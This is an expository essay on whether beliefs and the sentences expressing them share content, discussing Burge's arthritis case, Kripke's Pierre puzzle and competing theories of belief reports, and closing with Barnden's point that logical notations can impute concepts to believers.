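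A claim that a dog's internal state has the same content as "the cat is in the tree" needs evidence, such as whether the dog behaves differently when it has chased a squirrel up the tree. The sentence and the state are more likely to match in a person who learned the word and the concept together. If a child's parents correct her whenever she calls a cow a horse, the corrections may help to give her internal state its function, and the state may come to represent just what the word "horse" covers. But that depends on how her learning went. If she has never met a donkey, she could learn from every correction and still have a state that covers donkeys too.

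## Whether a belief and the sentence that expresses it share one content

Suppose the child who has learned the word "horse" without ever seeing a donkey now sees one and says, "There's a horse." English usage makes her sentence false. But if the internal state behind it covers donkeys as well as horses, the state is accurate. A false sentence and an accurate state can't have the same content. Yet she is sincere, and we normally assume that a sincere speaker says what she believes. Because she chose the words herself, we can't blame the mismatch on someone else's description of her belief.

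### The identity view

On the *identity view*, what a person believes is exactly what her sentence expresses. In *The Thought* (1918), Frege argued that thoughts are public, because if they were private, there would be my Pythagorean theorem and yours, and we could never contradict each other about it. Sandgren, in *Private Investigators and Public Speakers*, quotes a more recent supporter, Robert Stalnaker, who holds that beliefs and speech acts have the same objects and that semantics has to explain how utterances are related to those objects.

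The view makes communication easy to understand. Suppose Ben asks Ann whether their colleague Bronwyn is at work, and Ann answers, "Bronwyn is in her office." Until then, Ben thought Bronwyn might be in her office, at a café or at home. The proposition Ann's sentence expresses rules out the worlds in which Bronwyn is at the café or at home. If Ben trusts Ann, he comes to share her belief. Sandgren borrows the name "FedEx model" for this picture, in which a speaker sends a content and the hearer receives it unchanged.

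Agreement and disagreement are just as simple to explain. If a third colleague, Peter, has seen Bronwyn leave for morning tea, he rejects the proposition that Ann accepts, so they disagree even if neither mentions it. If two people believe the same proposition, their beliefs must either both be true or both be false.

The identity view has more trouble with people who don't know that two names belong to one person. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, describes a man called Fred who reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died. Fred admires Twain's books, but the news doesn't affect him personally. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, an eccentric neighbour of whom Fred was very fond, has died, and Fred is upset. Twain and Clemens were the same man. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, "Mark Twain has died" and "Sam Clemens has died" express the same proposition.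 Fred then already believed what the grocer told him, so the obvious explanation of his change of mood, that he had learned something new, is no longer available.

Frege's remedy was to give each name a *sense*, a way of presenting its bearer. The two names have different senses, so Fred does learn something from the grocer. But people who know different things about a man may attach different senses to his name, and Frege accepted that such people don't speak the same language with respect to that name. His view preserves the match between a person's sentences and her beliefs, but it gives up some of the shared meaning that made the identity view attractive. According to Sandgren, most philosophers who want to keep this match instead treat beliefs as less sensitive to what the believer doesn't know. They then need another explanation of why Fred became upset.

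### Autonomism

*Autonomism* is the view that we usually can't read the content of a belief off the sentence that expresses it, or vice versa. Sandgren finds the view in Lewis's *Naming the Colours* (1997) and defends it by asking what language and beliefs are for.

People use language to coordinate with each other, so the meaning of a word has to stay the same when one speaker gets it wrong. Sandgren borrows an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. An elderly woman praises Asian workers and advises a business owner to hire them, but she refers to them with slurs. She knows that other people object, but she thinks these are the right words, and she neither feels contempt nor means to express any. The words are still derogatory because of how the wider community uses them. If the meaning of a word changed with every speaker's misunderstanding, we would need to know a great deal about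 a stranger's opinions before we could understand what they said.

Beliefs guide action. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". To explain what someone does, we need to know what she herself believes, including her mistakes. Lois Lane is looking for Superman but walks past Clark Kent's desk because she doesn't believe that Clark is Superman. That would still be the explanation if everyone else in the city knew who Clark was.

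The content of a belief should therefore reflect many individual errors that the content of a sentence should not. If both requirements are right, the two contents will often differ.

Sandgren also argues that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's other beliefs. A detective hunting a masked vigilante known as the Kookaburra Queen has concluded that she is Bronwyn. When he learns that Bronwyn is in her office, he rushes there to arrest her. Somebody who hadn't reached that conclusion might do nothing. The example is less convincing than the one about Lois, because we can explain the arrest without supposing that the detective has an unusual belief about where Bronwyn is. He believes that she is in her office, as other people do, and he also believes that she is the Kookaburra Queen.

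Heck's treatment of Fred is a more serious challenge to autonomism. Heck argues that Fred does gain a new belief from the grocer, but that it may have the same content as the one he got from the newspaper. What Fred does and feels could then depend on which of the two beliefs he has. If so, beliefs can explain behaviour even if their contents are as public as those of sentences. But we want to explain Fred's grief by how he takes the world to be, and a difference between two beliefs with the same content looks more like a difference in wiring. Heck thinks this worry is an illusion, while an autonomist avoids it by letting the contents differ.

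### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient whose words seem not to match his beliefs. Philosophers now often call him Alf, as Segal notes in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*. Alf has had arthritis for years. He believes, correctly, that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers is more painful than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than cancer of the liver. One day he tells his doctor that he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Alf is surprised, gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

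Burge then imagines Alf in a different community. Alf has the same body, aches and physical history, and he has heard and spoken the same sounds. But the people around him, including doctors and dictionary writers, use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, some of which occur outside the joints. Alf's use of the word for the ailment in his thigh is therefore normal there.

We can compare the possible worlds in which Alf's sentence is true with those that fit his picture of his condition. Suppose he thinks his thigh has the same kind of trouble as his hands.

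| What is wrong with Alf's thigh | "I have arthritis in my thigh", as his own community uses it | The same words, as the imagined community uses them | Alf's picture of his thigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rheumatoid ailment like the one in his hands | False | True | Fits |
| A strained muscle | False | False | Doesn't fit |
| Nothing | False | False | Doesn't fit |

Let *s* be the sentence, L the language of Alf's community and L* the language of the imagined community. No possible world contains an inflammation of the joints in a part of the body that isn't a joint, so L(*s*) is the empty set. L*(*s*) contains the worlds in the top row, which are also the worlds that fit Alf's picture. So his picture matches what *s* means in L*, a language he doesn't speak.

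Sandgren's version of the story has a different patient, Freda, a basketball player who has heard that basketball players are prone to arthritis in their limbs. She and Alf could say the same words to the same doctor and mean the same thing by them. But Freda thinks she has a complaint that basketball players get, while Alf thinks a disease has spread from his hands. Although their assertions have the same content, on the autonomist's account their beliefs don't. Alf and his counterpart in the imagined community have beliefs with the same content but make assertions with different contents.

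If propositions are sets of worlds, an identity theorist has to say that Alf, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, believes the same thing as someone who thinks that 7 + 5 = 13, because both sentences are true in no world. That belief couldn't explain why he went to a doctor. The identity theorist can instead use finer propositions, built from concepts such as *arthritis* and *thigh*. Alf's belief then explains his visit with the help of other beliefs, for instance that arthritis is a disease and that doctors treat it. She could also deny that Alf's sentence is impossible. If people discovered that arthritis affects only joints, and this isn't part of what the word means, then perhaps arthritis occurs in thighs in some other possible world, and Alf's mistake is an ordinary factual one. But in Burge's story any dictionary could have corrected Alf, which suggests that the restriction to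 joints is part of what the word means.

### What Burge concludes

Burge holds that Alf believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and that this belief is false. Alf's counterpart doesn't have this belief, and probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all, not even that his father had it, because nobody in his community has a word for it that he could have picked up. Since everything inside the two men is the same, Burge concludes that the social environment must account for the difference in the contents of their beliefs. If he is right, a person can believe exactly what her sentence means without fully understanding it, and the case doesn't refute the identity view, though it seemed to.

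In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt sets out Burge's reasons for taking the belief literally. We normally take people at their word unless we have a reason not to. Alf isn't lying or deranged, he speaks English competently, and his earlier remarks on arthritis weren't odd. Even when we know about his mistake, it's natural to say that he falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh.

Alf's response to the doctor also seems to support Burge, but an autonomist can explain it. If Alf had believed only that his thigh had the same trouble as his hands, a lesson about the word "arthritis" would have given him no reason to change his mind, because he could have kept the belief and found another word for it. But the doctor also told him that the disease in his hands doesn't occur outside joints. This conflicts with his picture as well as his sentence, so an autonomist would also expect him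 to give up his view.

Pitt objects that a remark can be natural without being literally true. We mostly talk about other people's beliefs to predict what they will do, and an inexact description is often enough for that. If Alf doesn't literally believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, we learn nothing about what determines content by comparing him with his counterpart. Burge's argument therefore depends mainly on how we describe the real Alf.

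In a later example, Burge describes someone who understands the word he uses. Andy, as Pitt calls him, knows that people define sofas as pieces of furniture, but misleading evidence has convinced him that they are really works of art or religious objects, and he says that they aren't furniture. Because Andy knows what "sofa" means, we can't argue that he lacks the concept by saying he misunderstands the word. It is therefore harder to deny that he believes what he says, which makes Burge's conclusion more plausible for Andy than for Alf.

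### Two contents for one belief

The philosopher Brian Loar tried to accept Burge's conclusion and still explain behaviour by how things seem to the believer. As Pitt describes his theory, a belief has a *social content*, which depends on what words mean in the believer's community, and a *psychological content*, which depends on how she conceives of things. Alf's belief has the social content that he has arthritis in his thigh, and its psychological content reflects how he conceives of arthritis. Loar thought that only psychological content matters in explaining behaviour. In his view, that-clauses capture only social content, and we have no expressions designed to report psychological content.

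Pitt considers this last claim implausible. If someone understands a word just as her community does, her sentences using it should be able to express exactly what she thinks. So social and psychological content may coincide in ordinary cases, even if they are different kinds of thing.

His main objection is that a belief's two contents could contradict each other. He imagines a man, Paul, who thinks that some of the animals people call cats are really giant salamanders that look like cats, and that his neighbour owns one. Paul sees the animal in her garden and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt overhears him and concludes that he believes there is a cat there. If she is literally right, his belief has the social content that there is a feline mammal in the garden, but its psychological content is that there is a feline amphibian there. Paul knows that nothing can be both, so it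 seems unfair to attribute to him a single belief with both contents. A defender of Loar can reply that Paul reasons only with the psychological content, so his thinking is coherent. But this makes it less clear why the social content should count as part of what he believes, instead of belonging to the sentence alone, as an autonomist holds.

Psychological content in Loar's sense is a kind of *narrow content*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines as mental content that doesn't depend on the individual's environment. Philosophers disagree about whether any such content exists. Sandgren follows Lewis in tying belief content to the believer's own psychology, narrowly understood, but a weaker form of autonomism doesn't require belief content to be narrow. The content of the child's "horse" state may depend on the animals she has met, which were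 part of her environment, and the state may still apply to donkeys even though the English word does not.

David Chalmers also holds that beliefs have two kinds of content, but he thinks sentences have both kinds as well. Roughly, *primary* content depends on how the believer takes the world to be, and *secondary* content depends on which things she is actually thinking about. Fred's belief that Twain has died and his belief that Clemens has died have the same secondary content, because they concern the same man. Their primary contents differ. If it had turned out that the novelist was dead and the neighbour was a different man, still alive, the belief Fred got from the newspaper would have been true and the one he got from the grocer false. Primary content can explain why the grocer's news upset him, and he can share the secondary content with people who know only one of the names.

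Sandgren argues that if sentences have a public content, that content can explain communication, and we have less reason to give beliefs a secondary content as well. This answer is incomplete, because Ann and Peter disagree about where Bronwyn is even if they never say so. An autonomist needs something other than sentences to explain that disagreement.

### How a hearer learns anything

Suppose Ben knows that Bronwyn is the Kookaburra Queen and Ann doesn't. According to Sandgren's autonomism, Ann's belief that Bronwyn is in her office has a different content from the belief Ben forms when Ann tells him. On the FedEx model, Ann has failed to communicate. People nearly always know slightly different things about whatever they are discussing, so if both views were right, communication would hardly ever succeed. Since it often does, either autonomism or the FedEx model must be wrong.

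*Naming the Colours* provides a basis for a reply. Lewis asks how "red" can have a conventional meaning if people learn it from different examples. He imagines that every English speaker follows Australian football or rugby, but few follow both. It is common knowledge among football fans that the diagonal stripe on the Essendon club's jumper is red, so they can define red as the colour of that stripe. Rugby fans may never have heard of Essendon, but they have their own examples. No single definition is common knowledge to everyone, yet the two groups talk about red things without misunderstandings. The best explanation is that their definitions pick out the same things, or very nearly. Lewis thinks people can coordinate if they all know that each group has *some* definition and that the definitions agree about what is red. He calls this existential common knowledge.

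The definitions also have to agree when people discuss imaginary situations. Football fans wouldn't say that leaves would have been red if Essendon had changed its stripe to green, because they define red as the colour the stripe *actually* has now. Rugby fans treat their own examples the same way.

At the end of the article, Lewis shrinks the groups until each contains one person, with "his own private collection of coloured box-beetles". This alludes to Wittgenstein's image in which everyone has a box containing something they call a beetle and can look only into their own. Lewis sees no reason in principle why such people couldn't coordinate their use of language, although he adds that this would be very far from the real world. Sandgren takes the example to show that a signalling system can work even if the contents of different people's minds don't overlap at all.

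The coloured cloths Ann used to tell Ben where the cat was show how this is possible. Suppose when the cat is in the tree, Ann represents it as being near a nest she can see from her window, and she hangs out the red cloth. When Ben sees the cloth, he represents the cat as being somewhere he needs a ladder to reach. He fetches the ladder, and they both get the full payoff of 1. Their states have different contents, and neither knows how the other thinks of the place. The payoff depends only on Ann being in her state when the cat is in the tree and on Ben's state making him fetch the ladder.

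However, Ann's state and Ben's state do have to correspond to the same hiding place, just as the two definitions of "red" have to pick out the same things. Alf and his doctor don't meet this condition, because Alf applies "arthritis" to his thigh and the doctor doesn't. The doctor notices the misunderstanding and corrects it. She still learns from Alf's remark that his thigh hurts and that he thinks it has the same trouble as his hands, but she has to work this out from what she knows about patients, because the sentence isn't true in any possible world. Lewis's reply explains how people can communicate if they think of the same things in different ways, but it helps less when they apply a word to different things, as in the arthritis case.

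Sandgren explains silent disagreement by what beliefs are *about*, which he distinguishes from their content. Ann's belief and Peter's belief are both about Bronwyn, and they ascribe incompatible properties to her. This is enough for a conflict, whatever else Ann and Peter think about her. Similarly, Ann's answer succeeds if the belief Ben forms is about Bronwyn and about being in her office. A belief might be about Bronwyn because a causal chain leads from her to the believer, even if the believer doesn't recognise her. But people also disagree about numbers, which don't cause anything, and about witches, which don't exist. Sandgren acknowledges that a purely causal theory can't cover these cases, and he leaves open which theory should replace it.

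The object of a belief and the property the belief ascribes to it also look rather like what Chalmers calls secondary content. Sandgren would reply that a belief can be about the fountain of youth even though there is no such fountain for it to refer to. This difference is real, but in Bronwyn's case both theories explain the disagreement in much the same way.

The FedEx model also has difficulties unrelated to ignorance. If Ann tells Ben "I'm hungry", he should end up believing that Ann is hungry. If he received her belief unchanged, he would believe that he himself was hungry and look for food. Sandgren mentions Clas Weber's proposal that hearers adjust what they hear to allow for their relation to the speaker. An identity theorist can say instead that Ann and Ben both believe the proposition that Ann is hungry. But then something besides the proposition has to explain why Ann goes to the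 fridge and Ben doesn't.

### Whether thought or language comes first

The theories of mental content discussed so far mostly explain thought before language. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, calls this approach individualism. On this view, public sentences get their meaning from speakers' mental states, and those states don't get their content from public language. Lewis was an individualist in this sense. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, says it is important to Lewis's project to explain thought without starting from the interpretation of a language, because Lewis criticised a rival theory for assuming a language of thought.

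Individualism allows sentences and beliefs to match. If "arthritis" has its meaning because of what English speakers believe and intend, then many of them, or at least the doctors, presumably have beliefs that match it. But a convention depends on a whole population, and one member can differ from the others without changing it. An individualist can therefore accept that Alf's sentence and his belief have different contents.

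Other philosophers give language a larger part in thought. Wilfrid Sellars held that we understand the content of thoughts by analogy with the meaning of spoken sentences. According to Steiner, Michael Dummett went further and made the intentionality of mental states depend on that of language. Steiner objects that a creature without language then couldn't be directed at anything around it, which is hard to accept of a dog chasing a cat. Donald Davidson held that thought and language depend on each other. In "Rational Animals", a 1981 lecture published in 1982, he argued that having a belief requires the idea that beliefs may be mistaken, and that only creatures that communicate in a language have that idea.

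Speaks defends a view he calls communitarianism, on which a person's beliefs depend on the contents of her perceptions and on what she is disposed to do. For a speaker, this includes what she is disposed to do with the meaningful sentences of her community's language. The view suggests that Alf's readiness to accept "I have arthritis in my thigh" is part of what makes him believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. The public meaning of "arthritis" is then part of what he believes, so his belief can match the sentence much more easily than it could on an individualist view, and the match no longer depends on how well he learned the word.

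But this approach may be circular. Lewis explained what sentences mean by what speakers believe, and we can't accept that explanation while also explaining those beliefs by what the sentences mean. Speaks recognises this risk. His own account begins with perception and action, and he aims only to show that an alternative to individualism is possible. Because his account starts from perception, it also allows creatures without language to have beliefs, which avoids the objection to Dummett.

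When people have a language, the sentences they accept and what they perceive may give a belief different contents. The child looking at the donkey accepts the sentence "There's a horse", which would give her belief the content that "horse" has in English. But she has never learned to tell donkeys from horses, so her perception may give the belief a content that covers both. A communitarian has to explain whether the sentence or the perception determines what she believes.

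## What a belief report tells us about the believer

The child looking at the donkey chose her own words. If her father tells a friend, "She believes there's a horse in the field," he is using his words, and in his English "horse" doesn't cover donkeys. Most people would say he has described her correctly. But if her internal state covers both horses and donkeys, she may have no belief with exactly the content of his that-clause. Whether his report can still be true depends on what such a report requires of the believer.

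### The Specification Assumption

The main theories of belief reports share one requirement, which Bach (1997), in *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs*, named the *Specification Assumption*. Under this assumption, a report "S believes that p" is true only if the proposition that p is among the things S believes. This looks harmless, since it's hard to see how Ann could be right in saying that Ben believes the cat is in the tree if that isn't one of the things he believes.

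How much this demands depends on what it takes to believe a proposition. On Jaakko Hintikka's analysis, which the linguists Tancredi and Sharvit describe, a report is true if everything the person believes, taken together, entails the attributed proposition. Let B be the set of possible worlds in which all of Ben's beliefs are true, and let P be the set of worlds in which the attributed proposition is true. The report is true if

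B ⊆ P,

which means that every world in B is also in P. If Ben believes that the cat is in the oak, then the cat is in a tree in every world in B, so he also believes that the cat is in a tree. This seems right, even if no state of Ben's has that content on its own.

But if the attributed proposition is a truth of mathematics, P is the set of all worlds, and B is always a subset of that. The theory therefore implies that everybody believes every truth of mathematics, including the ones nobody has proved. If Alf believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and this is true in no world, then B is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the theory also implies that Alf believes everything, including that his thigh is healthy. A stricter theory has to specify which propositions a person believes without including everything that follows from them.

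### Lois Lane

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains a different problem with the help of Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She sincerely accepts the sentences "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". According to the principle of *disquotation*, someone who sincerely accepts a sentence, understands it and has thought about it believes what it expresses. So two reports seem to be true:

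1. Lois believes that Superman is strong.
2. She believes that Clark Kent is not strong.

Now suppose that a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition. Then "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express the same proposition, and the first report gives us another:

3. Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong.

By reports 2 and 3, Lois believes a proposition and its negation, although she has made no mistake in logic. The converse of disquotation makes things worse. According to this principle, if someone understands a sentence, thinks about it and still won't accept it, she doesn't believe what it expresses. Lois won't accept "Clark Kent is strong", so we also get:

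4. Lois does not believe that Clark Kent is strong.

Reports 3 and 4 contradict each other. This time the contradiction is in what we say about Lois, not just in what we say she believes.

Philosophers have usually concluded that we can't swap two names for the same person inside a that-clause. Frege's explanation was that a name in a that-clause refers to its sense rather than its bearer. On this view, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to different things in reports 1 and 3, so report 1 can be true and report 3 false.

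This works for Lois but not for many other reports. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." The word "I" presents Smith in a first-person way, which isn't how Alice thinks of him. Or suppose someone says that many people believe Smith will solve the problem. They probably all think of him differently, and the speaker can't be expected to know how. A follower of Frege can reply that Alice only has to think of Smith in a way suitably related to the speaker's. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it's hard to say which ways are suitably related. The reply also weakens the Specification Assumption, because the proposition Alice believes no longer has to be the one that Smith's words express.

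### Pierre and Paderewski

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) argued that it was a mistake to blame the swapping of names, because the same trouble arises without it. He used only disquotation and the principle that a translation of a true sentence is also true.

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He has heard about a distant city called "Londres" and says, "Londres est jolie." By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true, and by translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He learns to call the city "London" and sincerely accepts the sentence "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty. He hasn't withdrawn anything he said in French, because he assumes that the ugly city he lives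 in and the pretty one he heard about are different places.

There are four things we could say about what Pierre believes now, and Kripke finds all of them unsatisfactory.

| Does he believe that London is pretty? | Does he believe that London is not pretty? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | He must have given up his old belief, but he has not changed his mind about anything he believed in France. |
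| Yes | No | If an electric shock wiped out his French past, he would be just like his neighbours, who do believe it. Losing his memory can't have given him a new belief. |
| No | No | Both of the difficulties above arise together. |
| Yes | Yes | He contradicts himself, yet even a brilliant logician in his position couldn't find the mistake by logic. |

A variation on the story shows the problem with the last option. Suppose that in France Pierre had said only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. In England he decides that London is not pretty. We would report that he believes both "if New York is pretty, so is London" and "London is not pretty". Anyone who believes both should be able to infer that New York is not pretty. But Pierre would be reasoning badly if he did, since as far as he knows the two beliefs are about different cities.

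Looking at how Pierre identifies each city may not solve the puzzle, because he might identify both as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace. He learned this description once in French and once in English, so he can suppose that "Angleterre" and "England" are different countries, each with its own palace.

We could refuse to translate "Londres" as "London", but then we couldn't report in English what any French speaker believes about London. In any case, Kripke's second example needs no translation. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and accepts the sentence "Paderewski had musical talent". From other people, he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Because Peter doubts that politicians are musical, he assumes that these are two men and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". They were the same man, and disquotation alone implies that Peter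 believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none.

Kripke proposed no solution. He pointed out that we can describe Pierre completely and without contradiction by listing the sentences he accepts in each language and how he learned them, but that this description doesn't tell us whether he believes that London is pretty. According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, a popular response is that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. This is surely true, but we usually criticise people who contradict themselves for reasoning badly, and Pierre has reasoned well. This response therefore commits us to saying that someone can believe contradictory propositions without being irrational.

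### Requiring an exact match

One response to these cases is the *identity rule*, which says that "S believes that p" is true if and only if the proposition that p is the content of one of S's beliefs. If names contribute only their bearers to propositions, the rule implies that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong, and that Pierre and Peter each have contradictory beliefs. Supporters of the rule have to explain why the report about Lois sounds false. They can say that it's true but misleading, because it suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong".

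Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, reject this explanation, although Perry had once defended one like it. In Mark Twain's novel *The Prince and the Pauper*, the nobleman Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward dressed in rags and doesn't bow. Our best explanation is that Miles did not believe that the boy was of royal blood. The identity rule makes this report false, because Miles, like everyone else, believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, and the boy was Edward Tudor. First-person beliefs raise the same problem. In an example from the philosopher Ray Buchanan, a man in a restaurant sees himself in a mirror and doesn't recognise himself. He can think that the man in the mirror is hungry without believing that he himself is hungry, even though the thought is about him.

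A supporter of the identity rule could give names senses as well as bearers, but then Bob Smith's remark about Alice would be false. Under the rule, the child's father is also wrong if her state covers donkeys. Autonomists think beliefs and sentences usually differ in content, so if they accepted the rule, they would have to say that most belief reports are false. Anyone who thinks most reports are true has to reject either autonomism or the identity rule.

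### Describing a belief without specifying it

Bach gives up the Specification Assumption. Brogaard (2006) explains his view in *Beliefs Do Not Report Beliefs (More on the Specification Assumption)*. Bach holds that "S believes that p" relates S to the proposition that p, but that this proposition need not be the exact content of any of S's beliefs. The that-clause *describes* a belief whose content may be considerably more specific. On this *descriptive rule*, a report is true if S has a belief that the that-clause describes adequately, and context determines what is adequate.

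Peter might believe that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent and that Paderewski the statesman had none. These beliefs don't contradict each other. "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" describes the first belief well enough when people are talking about concerts, and "Peter believes that Paderewski had no musical talent" describes the second well enough when they're talking about governments. Bach concludes that the relation in these reports can't be belief itself, because Peter would then believe contradictory propositions. The relation also changes with context, but what Peter believes doesn't.

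But suppose Jason says, "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent," and Delia replies, "You're wrong, he doesn't." Brogaard points out that if Jason has the pianist in mind and Delia the statesman, both may be speaking truly. Then they don't disagree, although Delia has told Jason that he's wrong. Brogaard accepts this result and compares it to a theory of "know" on which the standard for knowing something varies with context. Bach could also say that a single conversation has a single standard, so only one of them is right. He would then have to explain which standard applies when neither speaker knows that Peter has mistaken one man for two.

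The descriptive rule also gives little guidance on when a description is inadequate. According to a summary of Bach (2000), in *A Puzzle about Belief Reports*, he leaves the relation between the that-clause and the belief unspecified. Without some limit on that relation, almost any report could count as true in some context.

David Chalmers's account has a clearer limit. According to Brogaard, in *Bach and Chalmers on Belief Reports* (2006), he holds that a report is true if the believer endorses a proposition *coordinate* with the attributed one. Two conditions must hold:

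- the two propositions concern the same things and ascribe the same properties to them, and
- the believer's proposition has a primary content, reflecting how she takes the world to be, that is appropriate to the sentence the ascriber used.

Lois's belief meets the first condition for the report "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong", because it concerns the right man and the right property. But she thinks of him as the hero in the cape. If that way of thinking of him isn't appropriate for a report that uses the name "Clark Kent", the report is false, as most people would expect.

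The child's case is harder for both Chalmers and Bach. Peter's beliefs are more specific than the words we use to report them, but the child's belief is less specific than her father's words, since her state covers more animals than "horse" does. The report seems to fail Chalmers's first condition, because she does not ascribe the property of being a horse to the donkey. Bach could say that the father's words still describe her belief adequately, but then he needs to explain how a that-clause can describe a content while adding something to it.

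### Resembling the ascriber's own belief

Stephen Stich's account in *A Content Theory of Belief* starts with the person ascribing the belief. When Ann says that Ben believes the cat is in the tree, she uses the sentence "the cat is in the tree" to pick out a belief she might have herself, and compares Ben's belief to it.

Stich assumes that straightforward assertions typically come about in a similar way. Several beliefs play a part, such as the belief that somebody has just asked a question, but one has the central role. When Ann reports Ben's belief, she means the belief of her own that *would* have the central role if she were now to say "the cat is in the tree" in the typical way. We can't define it as the belief she expresses when she says the sentence sincerely, because to say something sincerely is to say it because one believes it, and belief is what we are trying to explain. Nor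 can we rely on what people have actually said, because we can report that someone believes Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles, even though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted it.

Stich first requires Ben's belief to have the same content as this belief of Ann's. Later he relaxes the requirement, so that the two beliefs only have to be similar, in respects that depend on the context. This is the *similarity rule*, and it suits the child well. Her state resembles the belief her father would express with "there's a horse in the field". The same animal could cause either of them, and either could make someone run to the fence with a carrot. If the friend wants to know why she's running, the father's report is true. If the friend is a teacher who wants to know whether she can tell horses from donkeys, it may be false. (Whether the child's belief is itself false is a further question,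 because the animal is a donkey.)

Under the rule, the content of a report depends on the psychology of the person who makes it. Suppose Alf thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh and his doctor thinks it can't. If both say, "Alf's mother believes that she has arthritis," they are comparing her belief to different things. The difference may not matter in an ordinary conversation, but when it does, one report could be true and the other false, even though both speakers used the same words about the same woman at the same time.

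Like Bach, Stich has to limit what context can do, since any two states are similar in some respect. His rule also implies that the more a believer differs from us, the less we can say about her. The passer-by, for example, may have no belief much like the state of the dog under the oak. Stich could accept this, because he is trying to describe the everyday concept of belief and considers it an open question whether anything fits it.

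### The believer's own notions

Crimmins and Perry want to keep three ideas that seem to conflict: that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true report false, that a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, and that words mean the same inside a that-clause as outside it. To do so, they distinguish what a person believes, which is a proposition, from her *beliefs*, which are particular things in her head. Two people who believe the same proposition still have separate beliefs, just as two people with headaches have separate headaches.

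On their theory, a belief has parts. An *idea* stands for a property or relation, and a *notion* stands for an individual. King Arthur's belief that Yvain smote Kay contains his idea of smiting and his notions of the two knights. The idea has one place for the attacker and another for the victim, so this belief differs from the belief that Kay smote Yvain, although both have the same parts. A notion is often about the individual the person formed it to track. Someone who meets a man twice without recognising him the second time can therefore have two notions of him.

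Pierre has two notions of London, one from the stories he heard in France and the other from living in the city. When we say, "Pierre believes that London is pretty," we are also talking about one of these notions, although no word in the sentence refers to it. The report is true if we mean the notion he formed in France and false if we mean the other. Miles had one notion of the prince from hearing about his birth and another from meeting a boy in rags. The explanation of why he didn't bow is true because it concerns the second notion. Unlike Bach, Crimmins and Perry can keep the Specification Assumption, because the attributed proposition is still the content of one of the believer's beliefs. They add a condition about which belief it is.

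This gives the expected answers, but it makes a report more complicated than it looks. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" seems to relate a person to a proposition. Crimmins and Perry need a third element, which the speaker never mentions, and Brogaard counts it as an advantage of Bach's view that it doesn't need one. The speaker may also know nothing about the believer's notions. Someone who says that many people believe Bob Smith will solve the problem hasn't singled out a notion in each person's head. Perhaps she is talking about a class of notions, but then we need to know what they have in common. The theory also doesn't help with the father's report, because his daughter's difficulty is with her idea of a horse, not her notion of this animal.

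All of these theories assume that reports like the one about Miles can explain behaviour. Heck has used this assumption to argue that a that-clause is sensitive to the psychological role of a belief, meaning what the belief leads a person to do, feel and infer. Beliefs that play different roles are different beliefs. Because people care about one another's beliefs, we should expect ordinary language to have sentences that distinguish beliefs by role, and reports with that-clauses are those sentences. So a name in a that-clause must contribute something besides its bearer. The argument doesn't depend on intuitions about whether a particular report is true.

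But a language could meet this need in some other way. We can explain what Lois does by saying which sentences she accepts, or by adding that she doesn't know who Clark is. And the same that-clause fits both of Peter's beliefs about whether Paderewski was musical, one positively and one with a "not", so the words alone can't show which notion of Paderewski we mean. In *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, Heck also warns against confusing questions about the nature of belief, which belong to psychology, with questions about what belief reports mean, which belong to linguistics. There is no general reason, on this view, to think that a report can be true only if its that-clause has the very same content as one of the person's beliefs. These positions are compatible: a that-clause could tell us something about the role of a belief without matching its content exactly. (Some philosophers go further and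 compare that-clauses to the numbers we use in measuring temperature, which have no counterparts inside the thing we measure.)

### Crediting believers with concepts they lack

The father's report may credit his daughter with a concept of horses that excludes donkeys. In 1986, the computer scientist John Barnden found a similar problem in the logical notations that researchers had designed for representing beliefs. The main example in Barnden (1986), in *Imputations and Explications*, is an imaginary program that translates English into logic. It has no symbol for boiling, so it translates "the water is boiling" as "the water is forcibly expelling some water vapour":

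∃v (forcibly-expels(w, v) ∧ water-vapour(v)).

Here w is the water, and the formula means that there is something, v, which the water forcibly expels and which is water vapour. This may be good enough for sentences about kettles. But if the program handles "Mike believes that the water is boiling" in the same way, it produces

B(Mike, ∃v (forcibly-expels(w, v) ∧ water-vapour(v))),

where B stands for belief. This formula is a better translation of "Mike believes that the water is forcibly expelling some water vapour", which could be false even if Mike believes that the water is boiling. He may never have thought about vapour at all. Barnden calls this mistake *imputation*: the notation credits Mike with concepts that belong to the program's definition of boiling.

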